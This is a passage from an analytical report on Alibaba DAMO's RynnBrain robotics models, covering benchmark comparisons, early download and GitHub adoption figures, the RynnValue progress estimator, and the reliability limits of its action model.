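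NVIDIA's action models also seem to have improved. GR00T N1.5 did worse than π0 in DAMO's 2025 trials, while GR00T N1.7 did slightly better than π0.5 in July 2026. The tasks and robots were different, so this is only weak evidence of improvement.

The July report also shows that DAMO had nearly caught up with Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 on ERQA. The first RynnBrain-8B answered 32 fewer questions correctly than Google's model, and RynnBrain 1.1-122B-A10B answered two fewer. The new model was far ahead of Google's on pointing and on questions about the layout of rooms, but it still answered fewer of RoboSpatial's yes-or-no questions correctly (70.6%, compared with 79.3% for Google's model).

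But Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 dates from 2025, and Google has since moved on to Gemini Robotics-ER 2, which neither of DAMO's reports compares with RynnBrain. In the tests by Rasheed and colleagues, Gemini Robotics-ER 2 trailed GPT-6 Astra, a general model, on embodied understanding. General models may therefore be the main competition for a planner that can run on a distant server, though neither the February headlines nor DAMO's launch claim treated them as RynnBrain's rivals. RynnBrain has a stronger case when a robot maker needs a small model that it can run and change itself. Its closest rivals for that use are open models such as NVIDIA's.

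### Who uses RynnBrain

Alibaba has shown with Qwen that free models can attract developers. According to the Hangzhou government's *Alibaba's Qwen leads global open-source AI community with 700 million downloads* (2026), Qwen had overtaken Meta's Llama models in total downloads on Hugging Face by October 2025. That December, Qwen had more downloads than the next eight developers combined, including NVIDIA. The total of 700 million dates from mid-January, about a week before Alibaba claimed a billion downloads, so the two counts probably include different things.

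RynnBrain started on a much smaller scale. By 27 February, the Hugging Face page by Dang and colleagues showed 855 downloads of RynnBrain-8B over the previous month, which covers almost all the time since its release. That figure excludes the other model sizes and downloads from ModelScope, and many of the likely users are in China, where Hugging Face is blocked. There are also far fewer robot developers than people who want a chatbot or a coding assistant. Even so, 855 downloads do not suggest strong early demand.

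The same page listed four compressed versions of RynnBrain-8B, which need less memory, and one demonstration app, but no versions that anyone had trained further. Such lists depend on people naming the model they started from, and this one omitted three specialised models that DAMO itself had made from RynnBrain-8B. No hosting company on Hugging Face offered to run the model, so developers had to own or rent a suitable GPU.

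Interest had grown by late May, when *RynnBrain by alibaba-damo-academy*, a page on the index SourcePulse, recorded 768 GitHub stars for the project. A star is a kind of bookmark and doesn't show that someone has used the code. SourcePulse also found no chat group or development plan in the project's introduction. A robot maker would want both before basing a product on RynnBrain, to get help with problems and some assurance that DAMO would keep updating the model. RynnBrain 1.1-9B's Hugging Face count was 32 a day after release, which was too early to measure interest.

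DAMO itself has built on RynnBrain. Hugging Face's *RynnValue* describes a model that takes a video of a robot at work and estimates, for every frame, how many seconds remain until the task is done. The training labels come from the recordings' timestamps. If a recording ends in success after 20 seconds, the frame at 8 seconds is labeled 12. Nobody has to label the frames by hand, so DAMO could use thousands of hours of video.

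These estimates can help train a VLA by reinforcement learning. Suppose the estimate falls from 12 seconds to 9 as the gripper closes around a mug. That movement brought the robot closer to its goal and can earn a reward. If the mug then slips and the estimate jumps to 15, the movement that caused the slip can earn a penalty. Without these estimates, the robot might get a reward only at the end, and the training algorithm would have to determine which of many movements deserved it. RynnValue uses the same Qwen3-VL design as the first RynnBrain, which suggests that RynnBrain is a useful base for other robot models, but this is not evidence that anyone outside Alibaba uses it.

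Wuji, which makes the many-fingered hands used in the July trials, gave DAMO hardware for free, and DAMO also used robots from Unitree and Astribot. These trials were DAMO's own research, so they don't show that the three companies use RynnBrain in their products. In contrast, NVIDIA's Jensen Huang presented humanoids from the Chinese company AgiBot in January 2026 as an example of robots that rely on NVIDIA's technology, Axios reported. DAMO also trained RynnBrain's planning partly on AgiBot's public recordings.

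Independent tests would help robot makers choose a model. Press reports on the launch repeated DAMO's results without describing a test by anyone else, and the scores in the July comparison also come from DAMO. Because the weights are public, other groups can test RynnBrain on new questions or new robots without asking Alibaba.

It is also uncertain how much RynnBrain could earn for Alibaba's cloud. A customer who ran the VLA on a single local card, as DAMO did, would not need Alibaba's servers for that but might still rent them for training. DAMO's recipe for adapting the VLA takes 60,000 steps of 32 samples each, a small job compared with training a language model. Alibaba would earn more from robot makers that train many models, run large simulations or use the 122B planner, which needs a server.

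### The limits of open weights

RynnBrain is also arguably a modest step, whichever company leads. Dang and colleagues call the shortage of high-quality training data a "fundamental bottleneck" for models like theirs. Publishing weights does little to solve that shortage. A company that downloads RynnBrain gets a model that can find the handle of a mug, but it still has to record its own robot picking up mugs. The companies with the most robots at work may gain more from an open model than its developer does, because they can collect such recordings every day.

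The launch demonstrations were also simple. According to Hwang, the robot put an orange in a basket and took milk from a refrigerator. ChinaTalk, despite its praise, thought it too early to judge how well such robots and models work outside controlled settings.

The July trials were harder, but their results are still far from what a factory needs. The best version of RynnBrain-VLA succeeded in 55 of 60 attempts. At that rate, a robot making one attempt a minute would fail about 40 times in an eight-hour shift, and each failure might require a person to pick something up or clean up a spill. With only 60 trials, the true success rate could plausibly be between 82% and 96%, or about 17 to 87 failures per shift. To show with 95% confidence that a robot succeeds at least 99% of the time, a developer would need about 300 consecutive successes.
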